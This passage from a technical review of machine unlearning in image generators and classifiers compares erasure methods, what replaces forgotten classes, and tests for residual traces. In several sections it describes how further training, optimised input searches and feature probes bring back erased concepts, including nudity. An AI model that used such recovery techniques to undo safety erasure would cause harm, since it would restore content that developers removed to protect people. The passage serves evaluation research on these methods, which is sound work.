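| Method | Erased object, by name | Erased object, long description | Random other object | Similar object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 94.3% | 76.8% | 94.4% | 94.5% |
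| ESD | 10.3% | 38.3% | 87.8% | 74.6% |
| UCE | 17.4% | 26.2% | 93.4% | 86.0% |
| MACE | 1.4% | 29.5% | 91.6% | 79.4% |

MACE nearly eliminated the objects when a prompt named them, but they still appeared in 29.5% of images when a prompt described them. All three methods also impaired the generation of similar objects more than random ones. For example, models had trouble generating motorbikes after bicycles were erased. UCE looks the weakest of the three when prompts use names, but it did best on long descriptions and on similar objects, so a test using only names would have ranked the methods very differently.

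Results for styles were worse. The original model drew similar styles correctly in 68.7% of images, compared with 20.0% after ESD, 30.2% after UCE and 58.1% after MACE. This is hard to reconcile with the ESD paper's report of minimal interference between styles. That report was based on five artists and 13 volunteers. For unsafe content, long descriptions produced flagged images 39.4% of the time in the original model and 29.3–34.5% of the time after erasure.

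The descriptions don't properly test whether a model has forgotten celebrities. Even the original model produced the right person from a long description in only 7.5% of images. This left little to erase, so celebrities seem easy by comparison.

EMMA's timings should also be read with caution. Wei and colleagues report that altered models take several times as long as the originals to generate an image. But UCE only replaces numbers in existing matrices, which shouldn't slow generation, and its measured time ranged from 5 to 20 seconds depending on the type of concept. Differences in software are a more likely explanation.

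These tests use ordinary language. Gandikota and colleagues claimed in 2023 that users couldn't get round their erasure method, ESD, even if they had the model's weights. Chatthee, Sompong and colleagues (2026) note in *Push–Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* that crafted inputs have since brought back supposedly erased concepts. Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* that a model can stop showing a concept and still respond to it internally.

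### What newer methods changed

One recent approach trains only on the later denoising steps, which MACE already favours. In *Concept Unlearning by Modeling Key Steps of Diffusion Process*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested this by using ESD to erase nudity, training on different parts of the denoising process. Their own method, KSCU, trains on a gradually narrowing range of later steps and varies the wording of the prompt.

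| Method | Unlearning accuracy | FID |
|---|---|---|
| ESD, all steps | 88.2% | 15.4 |
| ESD, first 70% of steps | 90.4% | 69.7 |
| ESD, last 70% of steps | 85.9% | 15.2 |
| KSCU | 96.5% | 14.1 |

Training only on the first 70% ruined the images. Dropping the first 30% cut ESD's training time by 19%, but it made little difference to quality and made forgetting slightly worse. KSCU's higher scores must therefore come in good part from its other changes, such as the varied prompts.

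Chatthee and colleagues focus on close neighbours, and say that keeping Will Smith intact while erasing Barack Obama is still an unsolved problem. They blame methods that move the concept too far, either by pushing without a limit or by forcing it to match a distant substitute. Their method adjusts the key and value matrices and stops pushing once the concept has moved far enough. With $e_f$ for the embedding of the erased concept, $e_g$ for a generic one such as "person", and $\mathrm{sim}$ for cosine similarity, its two main losses are

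$$\max\big(\mathrm{sim}(We_f,W_0e_f)-m_{\text{push}},\,0\big),\qquad \max\Big(m_{\text{pull}}-\frac{\mathrm{sim}(We_f,W_0e_g)}{\mathrm{sim}(W_0e_f,W_0e_g)},\,0\Big).$$

The first loss pushes the concept away from its old representation until the similarity between them falls to $m_{\text{push}}$. The second makes the concept keep at least a fraction $m_{\text{pull}}$ of its original similarity to the generic concept. The paper sets $m_{\text{pull}}=0.4$, so a concept that starts with a similarity of 0.9 to "person" has to stay at 0.36 or above. Both losses are zero once both conditions hold.

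They tested the method on celebrities and styles that it hadn't used in training. It gave the best balance between erasing and preserving for celebrities, styles and copyrighted characters or products. On nudity, it did about as well as the best earlier method.

Most of these experiments use Stable Diffusion 1.4, a model from 2022. Many newer generators, including FLUX, use *flow matching*. Instead of predicting the noise, their networks predict a velocity, the direction in which a noisy image should change. ESD's formula still works if velocities replace the noise predictions, and *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) uses an adapted version for comparison. The same paper describes DVE, a training-free method that treats a concept as a direction in the velocity field. Chatthee and colleagues also got their method to work on FLUX, though their main comparisons use Stable Diffusion 1.4.

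## What appears in place of the forgotten class?

Suppose a generator without labels draws the ten digits equally often, and an engineer makes it forget the 1. The tenth of its output that used to show 1s must now show something else. A model retrained on the other nine digits would draw each of them 11.1% of the time. If every former 1 becomes an 8 instead, 8s make up 20% of the output and the other eight digits stay at 10% each. If the former 1s become static, the nine remaining digits stay at 10% each and a tenth of the images are useless. A test that counts only recognisable 1s would give all three models a perfect score.

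When someone requests the forgotten class from a model with labels, what they get depends on the method, and sometimes on what the engineer chose, because retraining provides no standard for what the output should be.

### What each method draws instead

Sun and colleagues describe the substitutes that three methods produce in diffusion models, and Mandal and Gottwald do the same for their VAEs. With Selective Amnesia added, the results are:

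| Method | Model | What appears instead |
|---|---|---|
| Selective Amnesia | MNIST, CIFAR-10, STL-10 | Static |
| Selective Amnesia | Stable Diffusion | A chosen surrogate, such as middle-aged men for Brad Pitt |
| SalUn | CIFAR-10 | One other class in 97.0–99.2% of images |
| SFR-on | CIFAR-10 | Images of nearly uniform colour |
| Forget vector | CIFAR-10 | A mix of other classes, the most common making up 18.0–27.8% |
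| Forget vector | DiT-XL/2 | Unrelated content, such as people and everyday objects |
| Gradient ascent | MNIST VAE | "The complement of 1's" |
| UNO | MNIST VAE | Mostly 8s, then 3s |
| UNO | CelebA VAE | Women's faces |

The training target explains much of what replaces the forgotten class. Selective Amnesia trains on static, and SalUn trains on a fixed wrong label, such as "ship" for "horse". For CIFAR-10, the forget vector's target points away from the class without specifying a replacement, so many different ones can appear. The mix is varied but uneven, since the most common class would make up only about 13% of a sample of 500 if all nine other classes were equally likely.

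SFR-on doesn't specify a replacement either, yet it produces plain squares of colour. This may be because the forget vector still has a target prediction, built from the original model's outputs, while SFR-on's gradient ascent only makes the old predictions worse. The classifier may have labelled some of these squares as cats, which casts doubt on SFR-on's FA of 7.4% for cats.

Gradient ascent on MNIST probably produces something like a photographic negative of a 1, because it trains the VAE to get the pixels of every 1 wrong. Such an image still shows the shape that the model should have forgotten.

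On DiT-XL/2, the images produced with the forget vector in place of the forgotten animal seldom resemble that animal even loosely. A classifier included the forgotten class in its five most likely labels for only 1.0–5.6% of the images, compared with 100% before forgetting.

In text-to-image models, forgetting can change the whole picture. Sun and colleagues compared several methods for removing nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4. SalUn reduced NudeNet's detections the most, by 93%, but it sometimes turned the scene into abstract patterns. AdvUnlearn, which trains the text encoder to resist crafted prompts, reduced them by 87% and sometimes produced an unrelated scene. The forget vector reduced them by 86% and largely kept the subject, pose and painting style. These descriptions of the scenes are based on five prompts, which the forget vector's developers chose.

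### Why a forgotten 1 becomes an 8

Mandal and Gottwald counted the digits in 500 images from one run of UNO. The number of 8s increased the most, followed by the number of 3s. Some former 1s also became 7s.

Their VAE's latent space has only two dimensions, so they could draw a map of it. They encoded 50,000 MNIST images, coloured each point by its digit, and smoothed the colours into regions. The region for 1 shares its longest border with the region for 8.

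The border matters because a decoder's output changes gradually as the latent vector changes. Training holds the other regions roughly in place, so the easiest way to lose the 1s is for neighbouring digits to expand into their region. Suppose 8 had 60% of the border, 3 had 25% and 7 had 15%, and the tenth of the output that used to be 1s were split in the same proportions. The 8s would rise from 10% to 16%, the 3s to 12.5% and the 7s to 11.5%, while the other six digits stayed at 10%.

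The map also suggests that forgetting 7 should mostly produce extra 9s, and Mandal and Gottwald say this happened, though they give no counts. This is better evidence than the first result because it matches a prediction from the map. However, they use the map to explain only the 8s, and nobody can draw such a map for their CelebA model, which has 512 latent dimensions.

For equal shares, they suggest adding a penalty on the digits' frequencies. If $s_k$ is the share of retained digit $k$, the natural choice is

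$$D_{KL}=\sum_k s_k\ln\frac{s_k}{1/9}.$$

This is zero when every retained digit has 11.1%, and 0.033 when one has 20% and the others have 10% each. It requires a classifier that recognises all the classes, and they did not test it.

### Redistribution by optimal transport

Some methods are designed to give the forgotten class's share of outputs to the retained classes. *Unlearning for One-Step Generative Models via Unbalanced Optimal Transport* introduces UOT-Unlearn, one such method for one-step generators.

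Optimal transport is the problem of turning one distribution into another as cheaply as possible, like reshaping a pile of sand with the least work. The ordinary version has to match the target exactly. The unbalanced version (UOT) may miss it, at a price:

$$\min_\pi\int c(x,y)\,d\pi(x,y)+D(\pi_0\,\|\,p_{\text{pre}})+D(\pi_1\,\|\,p_{\text{data}}).$$

Here $\pi$ is the transport plan, $c(x,y)$ is the cost of turning image $x$ into image $y$, and $p_{\text{pre}}$ is the original generator's distribution. The plan moves images from $\pi_0$ to $\pi_1$, which becomes the altered generator's distribution. The two divergence penalties keep $\pi_0$ and $\pi_1$ close to their targets.

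To make the model forget a class, the method makes that class expensive. A pretrained network converts a few hundred real images of the class into feature vectors (512 images for CIFAR-10), and their average serves as the centre of the class, or centroid. The forget region contains every image whose features lie within a cosine distance $m$ of the centroid. If $d$ is the distance for a new image $G_\theta(x_0)$, and $G_{\text{pre}}(x_0)$ is the original generator's image from the same noise, the cost is

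$$c=\begin{cases}\lambda\,(m-d) & \text{if } d<m,\\ \tau\,\|G_{\text{pre}}(x_0)-G_\theta(x_0)\|^2 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

With $\lambda=1$ and $m=0.34$, an image at a distance of 0.10 receives a penalty of 0.24. An image outside the region receives no penalty for its content, but it does receive one for every pixel that differs from the original picture.

Training alternates between the generator and a second network. This network learns where the altered generator produces too many or too few images compared with the original, and the generator then changes to correct those imbalances.

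A simplified calculation shows what the divergence penalty does. Ignore the cost of changing pixels, and suppose every forget-class image costs a fixed amount $a$. Starting from ten equal classes, the best share $q$ for the forget class minimises

$$aq+q\ln\frac{q}{0.1}+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{0.9},\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad \frac{q}{1-q}=\frac{e^{-a}}{9}.$$

With $a=1$, the forgotten class falls from 10% of generated images to 3.9%, and with $a=3$ to 0.55%. The other nine classes share the rest equally, so at $a=3$ each gets 11.05%, almost the same as after retraining. The penalty also rules out static, because it becomes infinite if the generator produces images that have zero probability under $p_{\text{data}}$.

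But no finite cost brings the share to zero in this calculation, whereas the paper argues that the best plan avoids the forget region entirely. The method uses no retained images, so in practice it substitutes the original generator's output for $p_{\text{data}}$. Because that output includes the forget class, the penalty pulls the model back toward generating it.

The pixel loss also works against an even split, because it is lowest for the replacement that looks most like the old picture. Turning a ship on blue water into an airplane against a blue sky may change fewer pixels than turning it into a frog.

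### How well UOT-Unlearn works

The experiments used two one-step generators of CIFAR-10 images, a consistency trajectory model (CTM) and MeanFlow. The table averages the results for forgetting automobiles, frogs and ships. PUL is the percentage reduction in forget-class images, and u-FID compares the output with real images of the retained classes.

| Method | CTM: PUL | CTM: u-FID | MeanFlow: PUL | MeanFlow: u-FID |
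|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 4.6 | – | 8.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 74.2% | 147.0 | 79.9% | 70.7 |
| Selective Amnesia | 72.5% | 51.6 | 80.5% | 41.5 |
| SalUn | 60.8% | 42.0 | 75.8% | 32.7 |
| VDU | 51.2% | 57.1 | 51.9% | 57.9 |
| UOT-Unlearn | 85.5% | 7.0 | 92.4% | 19.5 |

UOT-Unlearn is clearly the best on average, but the paper's claim that it consistently has the highest PUL is wrong. Selective Amnesia removed 91% of the automobiles from the CTM, compared with 80% for UOT-Unlearn. SalUn removed 99% of the automobiles from MeanFlow, compared with 91% for UOT-Unlearn. Gradient ascent also removed more ships from the CTM than UOT-Unlearn did, but it ruined the model.

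The quality gap is also partly a result of the set-up. For this comparison, both Selective Amnesia and SalUn trained the generator to produce random noise in place of the forget class. The u-FID in this comparison covers all of the model's images, while the version that Panda and colleagues used leaves out those of the forget class. Even if the two methods had worked perfectly, about a tenth of the output would have been noise, which would have worsened their u-FID.

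There is little evidence that the freed share spreads over the retained classes. In a test with points on a plane, the original generator produced three clusters. UOT-Unlearn moved the points of one cluster into the other two, while VDU scattered them outside both. For photographs, the only evidence is sample images in which ships turn into other things with a similar layout. The classifier that measured PUL could have counted how many became airplanes, trucks or birds, but the paper doesn't report these counts.

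On ImageNet, the method made MeanFlow forget goldfish, with a PUL of 85%, while u-FID rose from 11.6 to 20.2. This version of MeanFlow takes class labels as input. Training used only the labels for goldfish and 36 other aquatic classes, so that goldfish would turn into something related. The u-FID covers only those 36 other classes, which leaves the remaining 963 unchecked.

### Inverse distillation

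Leonov and colleagues build forgetting into distillation, which trains a fast one-step generator to reproduce the output of a slow multi-step teacher. The teacher can be a flow-matching or diffusion model.

In ordinary inverse distillation, a third network called the fake model learns to denoise the generator's images. If those images had the same distribution as the teacher's training data, the fake model and the teacher would make the same predictions. Any difference between their predictions therefore indicates how to improve the generator.

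Inverse distillation unlearning (IDU) trains the fake model on a mixture of real forget-class images $p_F$ and generated images $p_\theta$:

$$p_{\text{mix}}=\rho\,p_F+(1-\rho)\,p_\theta .$$

Suppose a teacher was trained on ten digits in equal numbers, and the mixture is 10% real 1s, which are the forget data ($\rho=0.1$), and 90% generator output. If a tenth of the generator's output is also 1s, they make up $0.1+0.9\times0.1=19\%$ of the mixture, compared with 10% of the teacher's distribution. The mixture matches the teacher's distribution only when the generator draws no 1s and draws every other digit 11.1% of the time, since $0.9\times0.111=0.1$. Leonov and colleagues prove more generally that when $\rho$ equals the forget data's share of the training set, the best generator reproduces exactly the retained data.

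IDU is the only method here whose ideal solution has the same class shares as the retrained reference model. Training requires only the teacher and some forget-class images, with no labels, though Leonov and colleagues also used retained images and a classifier to choose $\rho$.

IDU made CIFAR-10 generators forget automobiles and trucks together. With a diffusion teacher, automobiles fell to 1.11% of the output and trucks to 1.25%. The FID was 3.15 (lower is better), compared with 2.82 when the teacher was retrained without the two classes and then distilled. With a flow-matching teacher, the shares were 0.56% and 0.39%, and the FID was 5.81, compared with 5.12 for the retrained version. On MNIST, where IDU removed 3s and 7s, its FID for flow matching was better than the retrained version's, 3.57 compared with 5.72, but only because the retrained generator drew poor 2s.

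These figures look better than UOT-Unlearn's. For automobiles, frogs and ships, IDU's FID ranged from 3.0 to 4.2, compared with 5.1 to 9.9 for UOT-Unlearn on the CTM. But the two teams started from different generators, so the gap may not be due to the method alone.

Leonov and colleagues don't report the shares of the retained classes either, and those shares may not have been even. When they distilled the flow-matching teacher without any forgetting, automobiles fell from 12.5% of the output to 7.6%, and trucks from 11.2% to 8.8%. Distillation could also have shifted the shares of the retained classes during forgetting.

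In a model with labels, the engineer can choose the substitute during distillation. SFD does this by training the one-step generator to match the teacher's predictions for a safe class whenever it receives the forgotten label. Leonov and colleagues cite an FID of about 3.1 for SFD after it forgot airplanes, with airplanes still appearing in 0.36% of images. IDU, which doesn't use labels, had an FID of 3.54, and airplanes appeared in 0.58% of its images.

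### When the forget weight is too strong

Two of the ten CIFAR-10 classes make up 20% of the data, so the theorem recommends $\rho=0.2$. Leonov and colleagues tried other values. Each cell gives FID, then the percentages of automobiles and trucks.

| $\rho$ | Flow-matching teacher | Diffusion teacher |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6.72 / 3.04 / 5.02 | – |
| 0.1 | 6.21 / 3.75 / 3.80 | – |
| 0.2 | 5.64 / 3.35 / 3.04 | 3.15 / 1.11 / 1.25 |
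| 0.4 | 5.87 / 0.62 / 0.48 | 3.53 / 0.74 / 0.60 |
| 0.6 | 5.81 / 0.56 / 0.39 | 4.68 / 1.16 / 0.76 |
| 0.8 | 8.59 / 0.38 / 0.32 | 6.29 / 0.81 / 0.58 |
| 0.9 | training failed | 10.36 / 12.05 / 9.55 |

At $\rho=0.9$, the generator with the diffusion teacher produced automobiles and trucks about as often as one that had not been trained to forget them, and its images were much worse. A likely reason is that only a tenth of the fake model's training data then comes from the generator, so the fake model provides little information about the generator's mistakes.

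The flow-matching version worked best at 0.6, three times the theoretical value. However, the forgotten classes often became more common again after about 20,000 updates, so the engineer has to stop training before that happens. Leonov and colleagues did not see this reversal with the diffusion teacher.

UOT-Unlearn shows a similar pattern. A forget weight of $\lambda=0.1$ was too weak to make the CTM forget ships, but $\lambda=5$ gave a lower PUL and a worse u-FID than $\lambda=1$. A margin of 0.30 or less made the forget region too small to cover all the ships, and 0.40 or more extended it into neighbouring classes.

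### Changes to images that should have stayed the same

Substitution can also alter retained images that share features with the forget class. After Mandal and Gottwald used UNO to remove male faces from their CelebA model, the women who replaced the men often had broader smiles. Mandal and Gottwald link this to research showing that women smile more than men in photographs. Women's faces also had more eye make-up than before and looked more feminine in general. Faces with few or no male features hardly changed.

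Retraining would also produce part of this change. If 55% of the women in a dataset smile and 40% of the men do, a model whose output is 29% male will draw smiles in about 51% of its images. A model retrained on only the women will draw smiles in 55%. But there is no reason for retraining to make women look more feminine than the women in the data. That change suggests that UNO moved the whole output away from "male", including images that already showed women. Mandal and Gottwald judged these changes by eye from sample pairs, so the size of the effect is unknown.

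In another experiment, Mandal and Gottwald removed men with black or brown hair. The model turned them into dark-haired women, although making the men blond would also have removed the class. Blond men, men in hats and women stayed roughly the same. They conclude that the model forgot one feature of the combined class and kept the other. This may be because CelebA has many more dark-haired women than blond men, which would make "dark-haired woman" the nearest well-populated region, much as 8 was for 1.

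Removing dark, opaque glasses from a face sometimes left dark patches around the eyes in the new image, but removing clear glasses did not. Mandal and Gottwald suspect that their small model confuses dark lenses with dark skin around the eyes, and that a larger model might not.

Diffusion models show side effects too. When Mandal and Gottwald replaced golden retrievers with Labradors in DiT-XL/2, images of other classes changed noticeably but still showed the right class. On CIFAR-10, Sun and colleagues compared images of retained classes generated from the same starting noise before and after forgetting. The average pixel difference was 0.023 for the forget vector, 0.085 for SalUn and 0.086 for SFR-on. This comparison favours the forget vector, because they generated two candidates for each of the 45 images and kept the one whose forget-vector version a classifier recognised more confidently.

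### Noise or a plausible substitute?

Static suits cases where people need to know that something is missing. A researcher who requests a zero and gets static can see at once that the model has lost the class. Static is also easy to filter out, which matters when someone uses a generator to make training data for a classifier. SalUn's ships would instead enter the dataset labeled "horse" and teach the classifier to call ships horses.

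But static also reveals what the developer removed. Anyone can request all 1,000 ImageNet labels and list the ones that return static. This does little harm when the class is a breed of dog, but a person who wants their likeness removed may not want others to learn that the model could once generate their face.

For a public image tool, a related substitute is usually more useful than static, and the provider can avoid deceiving users by adding a notice. Without one, users may never realise that the model replaced what they asked for. Many people who requested a golden retriever would accept a Labrador, whereas an unrelated substitute such as a moped would be easy to notice.

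In a model without labels, static spoils a fixed share of everything the model produces, so redistribution is the better aim. Redistribution is also the hardest replacement to notice. A face generator that has forgotten men produces only women, and no single image shows that men are missing. A developer who chooses redistribution should therefore publish the share of each class before and after unlearning. The papers on UOT-Unlearn and IDU do not report these shares.

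## Is the class gone from the model, or only from its outputs?

A residual trace is anything in an altered model's weights that makes the forget class easier to bring back than it would be in the retrained reference model. The comparison matters because a model never trained on 0s can already draw the loops in 6, 8 and 9, and may need only a little help to draw a 0. That ability doesn't come from training on 0s, so it isn't a trace.

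Output tests can't rule out that a trace of the class remains in the model, however many images they use. Suppose a digit generator has a table that turns each label into a list of numbers and a decoder that turns the list into a picture. An engineer copies the list for 7 over the list for 0. Every request for a 0 now produces a 7, so FA is zero, and the other nine digits are unchanged. But the decoder can still draw zeros, and will do so again if the engineer puts the old list back. A retrained reference model that happened to draw 7s for its unused label would produce the same pictures.

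In a real network, any trace of the class would be spread over millions of weights that nobody can read directly. Researchers therefore change, for example, the weights, the input or the activations, and measure how readily the class returns. Each test tries only one way of restoring the class, so its failure doesn't rule out the others.

### Relearning from 20 images

Mandal and Gottwald ran relearning tests on their VAEs. They trained each altered model for 50 steps on 20 forget-class images, did the same to a retrained reference model, and compared how far the share of forget-class images rose:

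$$\Delta p=\frac{\big|p^{(50)}-p^{(0)}\big|}{\big|p^{(50)}_{\text{ref}}-p^{(0)}_{\text{ref}}\big|}.$$

Here $p^{(t)}$ is the share after $t$ steps. A ratio of 1 means the class came back as much as in a model that had never seen it, and a ratio above 1 suggests that a trace of the class remained in the model.

They generated 128 images for each measurement, so every share is a whole number of images out of 128. Only one set of counts fits the published ratios, which makes it possible to work out how many more forget-class images each model produced after relearning:

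| Model | MNIST ratio | Extra 1s, out of 128 | CelebA ratio | Extra male faces, out of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 1 | 111 | 1 | 70 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.000 | 0 | – | – |
| Ascent and descent | 0.315 | 35 | – | – |
| Surgery | 0.288 | 32 | 1.329 | 93 |
| UNO | 0.270 | 30 | 1.357 | 95 |
| UNO-S | 0.288 | 32 | 1.529 | 107 |
| Moon and colleagues | 0.261 | 29 | 1.443 | 101 |

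On CelebA, the share of male faces rose by 73 to 84 percentage points in the altered models and by 55 in the reference. The smallest gap between an altered model and the reference, 18 points, is about three times the standard error for a sample of 128 images, so sampling error is unlikely to explain it. But each figure comes from a single run, and a different choice of 20 photographs might have changed it. The four methods also aren't four independent results, because all of them are compared with the same reference run.

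On MNIST, the altered models regained the class much less than the reference did. The differences between methods are too small to interpret, since UNO and surgery differ by two images.

Mandal and Gottwald take the MNIST result as a sign that the models had forgotten the digit. That may be right, but a low ratio doesn't prove it. Removal means behaving like the reference, so the target ratio is 1, and a model at 0.27 doesn't behave like the reference either. Gradient ascent has the lowest ratio in the table because it ruined the model (its FID was 612), and 50 steps weren't enough to repair it. UNO's model still drew the other digits well, so damage doesn't explain its ratio. However, unlearning could have left it slower to learn anything new. Teaching both models a shape that neither has seen, such as a letter, would test this. If the altered model were slow at that too, its low ratio would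 be weak evidence that it had forgotten the digit 1.

After 50 steps, at least 87% of the reference's images showed a digit, even though it had not been trained on that digit before the test. Because this score is so close to the maximum, a curve of the share over time would be more informative than a single reading at step 50.

This ratio can't be computed for ImageNet because DiT-XL/2 has no retrained reference model. Mandal and Gottwald say ESD was particularly resistant to relearning on ImageNet, which is hard to reconcile with what other researchers found in Stable Diffusion.

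### When training on other classes brings the class back

A relearning test supplies images of the forget class, so some of the regained ability comes from those images. If the class returns without them, that is stronger evidence that the model kept a trace of it. In *Towards Irreversible Machine Unlearning for Diffusion Models*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) made CIFAR-10 diffusion models forget one class, then trained them further on only the nine retained classes. Before the further training, the classifier found the forget class in none of 1,000 requested images. The table gives the highest share of images in which it found the class afterwards, as a range over five forget classes.

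| Method | Peak share of the forget class after further training |
|---|---|
| SFR-on | 96–100% |
| SalUn | 19–81% |
| DiMUM | 3–25% |

Nothing in the further training showed these models what an automobile looks like, so the ability to draw one must have stayed in the weights. The SFR-on result may not apply to the method as published, though, because Yuan and colleagues ran it for 2,000 steps, far more than the 50 repetitions its developers used on CIFAR-10, and it was already damaging the other classes.

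The original weights are near a minimum of the loss on the retained classes. Forgetting moves the weights away from that minimum, and further training on the retained classes moves them back toward it. SFR-on's repair steps rely on this effect and have to stop early because of it, but someone who trains the model later has no such reason to stop.

Yuan and colleagues' own method, DiMUM, is close to Selective Amnesia with photographs as the surrogate. It trains the model to draw real images of another class for the forgotten label, using the ordinary denoising loss. They argue that this lets the weights settle at a new minimum, so later training is less likely to move them back. Doubling the number of unlearning steps kept the returning share below 6% for birds, cats and deer, the three classes that had come back most often. But they requested each class only by its label, which DiMUM had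 trained the model to associate with another class. The model may still be able to draw birds when they are requested in some other way.

The same thing happens in text-to-image models. Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) call it *concept resurgence* in *Unstable Unlearning*. They erased concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with seven methods, then trained the models on randomly chosen images of other concepts of the same kind. They erased 100 people at once for celebrities, and automobiles, ships and birds for objects. The figures are the shares of requested images that showed an erased concept, for the four methods covered earlier.

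| Method | Celebrities, before | Celebrities, after | Objects, before | Objects, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4% | 95.0% | 19.2% | 99.0% |
| SalUn | 36.3% | 93.9% | 83.1% | 91.3% |
| MACE | 4.2% | 39.1% | 4.5% | 3.3% |
| UCE | 0.1% | 0.4% | 2.3% | 3.0% |

ESD's erasure was almost completely undone, while UCE's hardly changed. SalUn's result on objects is not very informative, because SalUn had barely erased them. A small change can be misleading for the same reason. On prompts for violence, hate, harassment and self-harm, UCE's rate of flagged images rose only from 65% to 67%, but the erasure had already failed at 65%.

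Erased concepts sometimes reappeared in response to prompts for something else. One model that was supposed to have forgotten automobiles drew one when prompted for an airplane.

Suriyakumar and colleagues also proved that, in a linear diffusion model, some of the erased concept must return whenever the gradients of the new training overlap even slightly with the directions that the erasure changed. An ordinary update seems unlikely to avoid all overlap in a network whose concepts share most of their weights.

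### Membership inference

Mandal and Gottwald also tried membership inference, a test of whether particular images were in the training set. It could hardly have detected forgetting, because it barely distinguished training images from unseen ones even in the original models. For the digit 1, the probability that a training image had a lower loss than an unseen one was 0.484 in the original VAE and 0.480 after UNO, where guessing gives 0.5. For male faces, the figures were 0.502 and 0.503. For golden retrievers in DiT-XL/2, the figure was 0.544 both before and after, but with only 50 unseen photographs, the 95% confidence interval ran from about 0.42 to 0.66.

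The clearest signal came from the digits the MNIST model was supposed to keep. The attack's advantage on them fell from 5.4% to 1.4% after UNO, but that doesn't show whether the model forgot the 1s. Mandal and Gottwald conclude only that unlearning didn't make the models leak more about their training images, and the results support that.

### Changing the input instead of the weights

Tests by Lu and colleagues suggest that UCE removes concepts less thoroughly than ESD does, even though UCE is more stable under further training. They kept the weights fixed and searched automatically for inputs that would bring the concept back. The first two columns give the share of images in which a classifier found the erased concept, and the last gives its accuracy on unrelated concepts.

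| Method | Ordinary prompt | After the input search | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 71.3% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 70.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 52.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 52.2% |

The two methods that resisted the search best also did the most harm to the model's other outputs. STEREO trains the model against such searches, which partly explains its good result. When Lu and colleagues had the STEREO-trained model finish pictures that the original model had begun, the concept appeared in 21% of them, compared with 3% for gradient ascent.

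Both kinds of test give the model some help, because an optimised input can describe a concept through its parts and a half-finished picture of a dog already contains some of the dog. Lu and colleagues also masked part of a picture and had each model fill it in. The classifier recognised the concept in 62–69% of the completed images under every method, even gradient ascent, presumably because those images still included the unmasked part. Their similarity score for the masked area alone is a fairer measure, and STEREO did best on it.

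### SAE-Audit

Shi and colleagues used a method called SAE-Audit to examine the internal features of Stable Diffusion 1.4. It uses sparse autoencoders, the tool behind SAeUron, to find features that respond less to a concept after erasure. It then strengthens those features while the erased model generates an image, and a detector checks whether the concept reappears. As a control, the audit does the same with randomly chosen features.

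The study covered 13 concepts and six erasure methods: ESD-x, ESD-u, UCE, MACE and two newer ones, SPEED and SDErasure. Of the 78 combinations, 67 had enough suitable images to test. Shi and colleagues counted a concept as recovered if it appeared significantly more often than with random features, and by at least 20 percentage points.

| Kind of concept | Combinations tested | Recovered |
|---|---|---|
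| Objects and nudity | 28 | 26 |
| Artistic styles | 19 | 5 |
| Copyrighted characters and logos | 20 | 9 |

After UCE had erased cats, the audit brought them back in 76% of images, while random features brought them back in none. Random features restored a concept in less than 10% of images in all but two combinations, so disturbing the network isn't enough by itself to bring a concept back. Monet's style did not return under any of the six methods.

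The main difficulty is that the probe carries information from the original model. Its strengthened features use values measured when the model could still draw cats, and the probe could produce the concept even when the prompt didn't mention it. The erased model may still contain the information needed to draw cats and have lost only the link between the word and the image, or it may be generating cats from what the probe supplied. The random control can't separate these explanations. A version of Stable Diffusion trained without cats could, but it would be very expensive to make. Shi and colleagues say that how much information remains after erasure is unresolved.

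The totals also somewhat overstate the audit's success, because the table counts a combination as recovered if either of two rules for choosing where to intervene worked. Individually, the rules recovered 22 and 37 of the 67 combinations. Some design choices also drew on earlier results from the same test scenes. In a fresh test of cats after UCE, with the probe fixed beforehand, the detector found cats in 7 of 48 images and in none of the 48 controls. This difference is evidence of an effect but falls short of the 20-point margin. A fresh test on FLUX with a dog breed gave 11 of 48, against 8 of 48 for the control, a difference that could easily be chance.

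A detector can also mistake fur texture for a cat, so three people judged a sample of the images from the cat experiment. They found a recognisable cat in the requested scene in 10 of 20 images with the probe and 1 of 20 with random features.

Styles may remain in the model despite their low recovery rate. A cruder intervention that Shi and colleagues included for comparison brought back the brushwork of Van Gogh, Monet and Kirchner, which SAE-Audit had mostly failed to recover. A style may depend on small changes across many features, while the audit adjusts only a few dozen.

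### Suppression or deletion in classifiers

Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, ran a similar test on image classifiers. They took a network pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a large set of photographs, and trained it further on CIFAR-10 or Imagenette. Then they applied 12 unlearning methods to make it forget birds or gas pumps. To test each altered network, they took the original network's values for features specific to the forgotten class and inserted them into one of the altered network's middle layers. If the altered network then named the class correctly, they concluded that the method had only suppressed it.

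For eight of the 12 methods, accuracy on the forget class recovered to more than 80% in at least one layer on both datasets. SalUn's accuracy on birds rose from 0% to 96%. The accuracy of a method the study calls "Retrain" also rose, to 99.6%.

"Retrain" started from the pretrained network, which had presumably seen many birds, so it isn't a retrained reference model in the sense used here. Jang and colleagues conclude that features from pretraining survive when the later training leaves the class out. This matters because most developers start from somebody else's pretrained model.

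But if nearly every method recovers, including retraining, the test itself may be supplying much of what it finds. It inserted and amplified values taken from a network that could recognise birds, recorded while that network processed a bird image. Jang and colleagues report no control with random features, so their evidence on this point is weaker than SAE-Audit's.

Only EU-K stayed at 0% in every test. It resets some of the network's layers and retrains them, which Jang and colleagues count as deletion. However, an inserted feature has an effect only if later layers can still use it. A reset layer may have lost that ability while the layers before it still detect birds as before. EU-K may therefore have hidden the trace from this test without removing it.

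### Making relearning slower

If nobody can guarantee removal, a developer can at least try to make relearning take longer. Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, define a score for this. They retrain the altered model on the forget data and add up how far its loss is above the best achievable value at each step:

$$\mathrm{RCD}=\sum_{t=0}^{K}\big[\mathcal L(\theta_t,D_f)-\mathcal L(\theta_f,D_f)\big],$$

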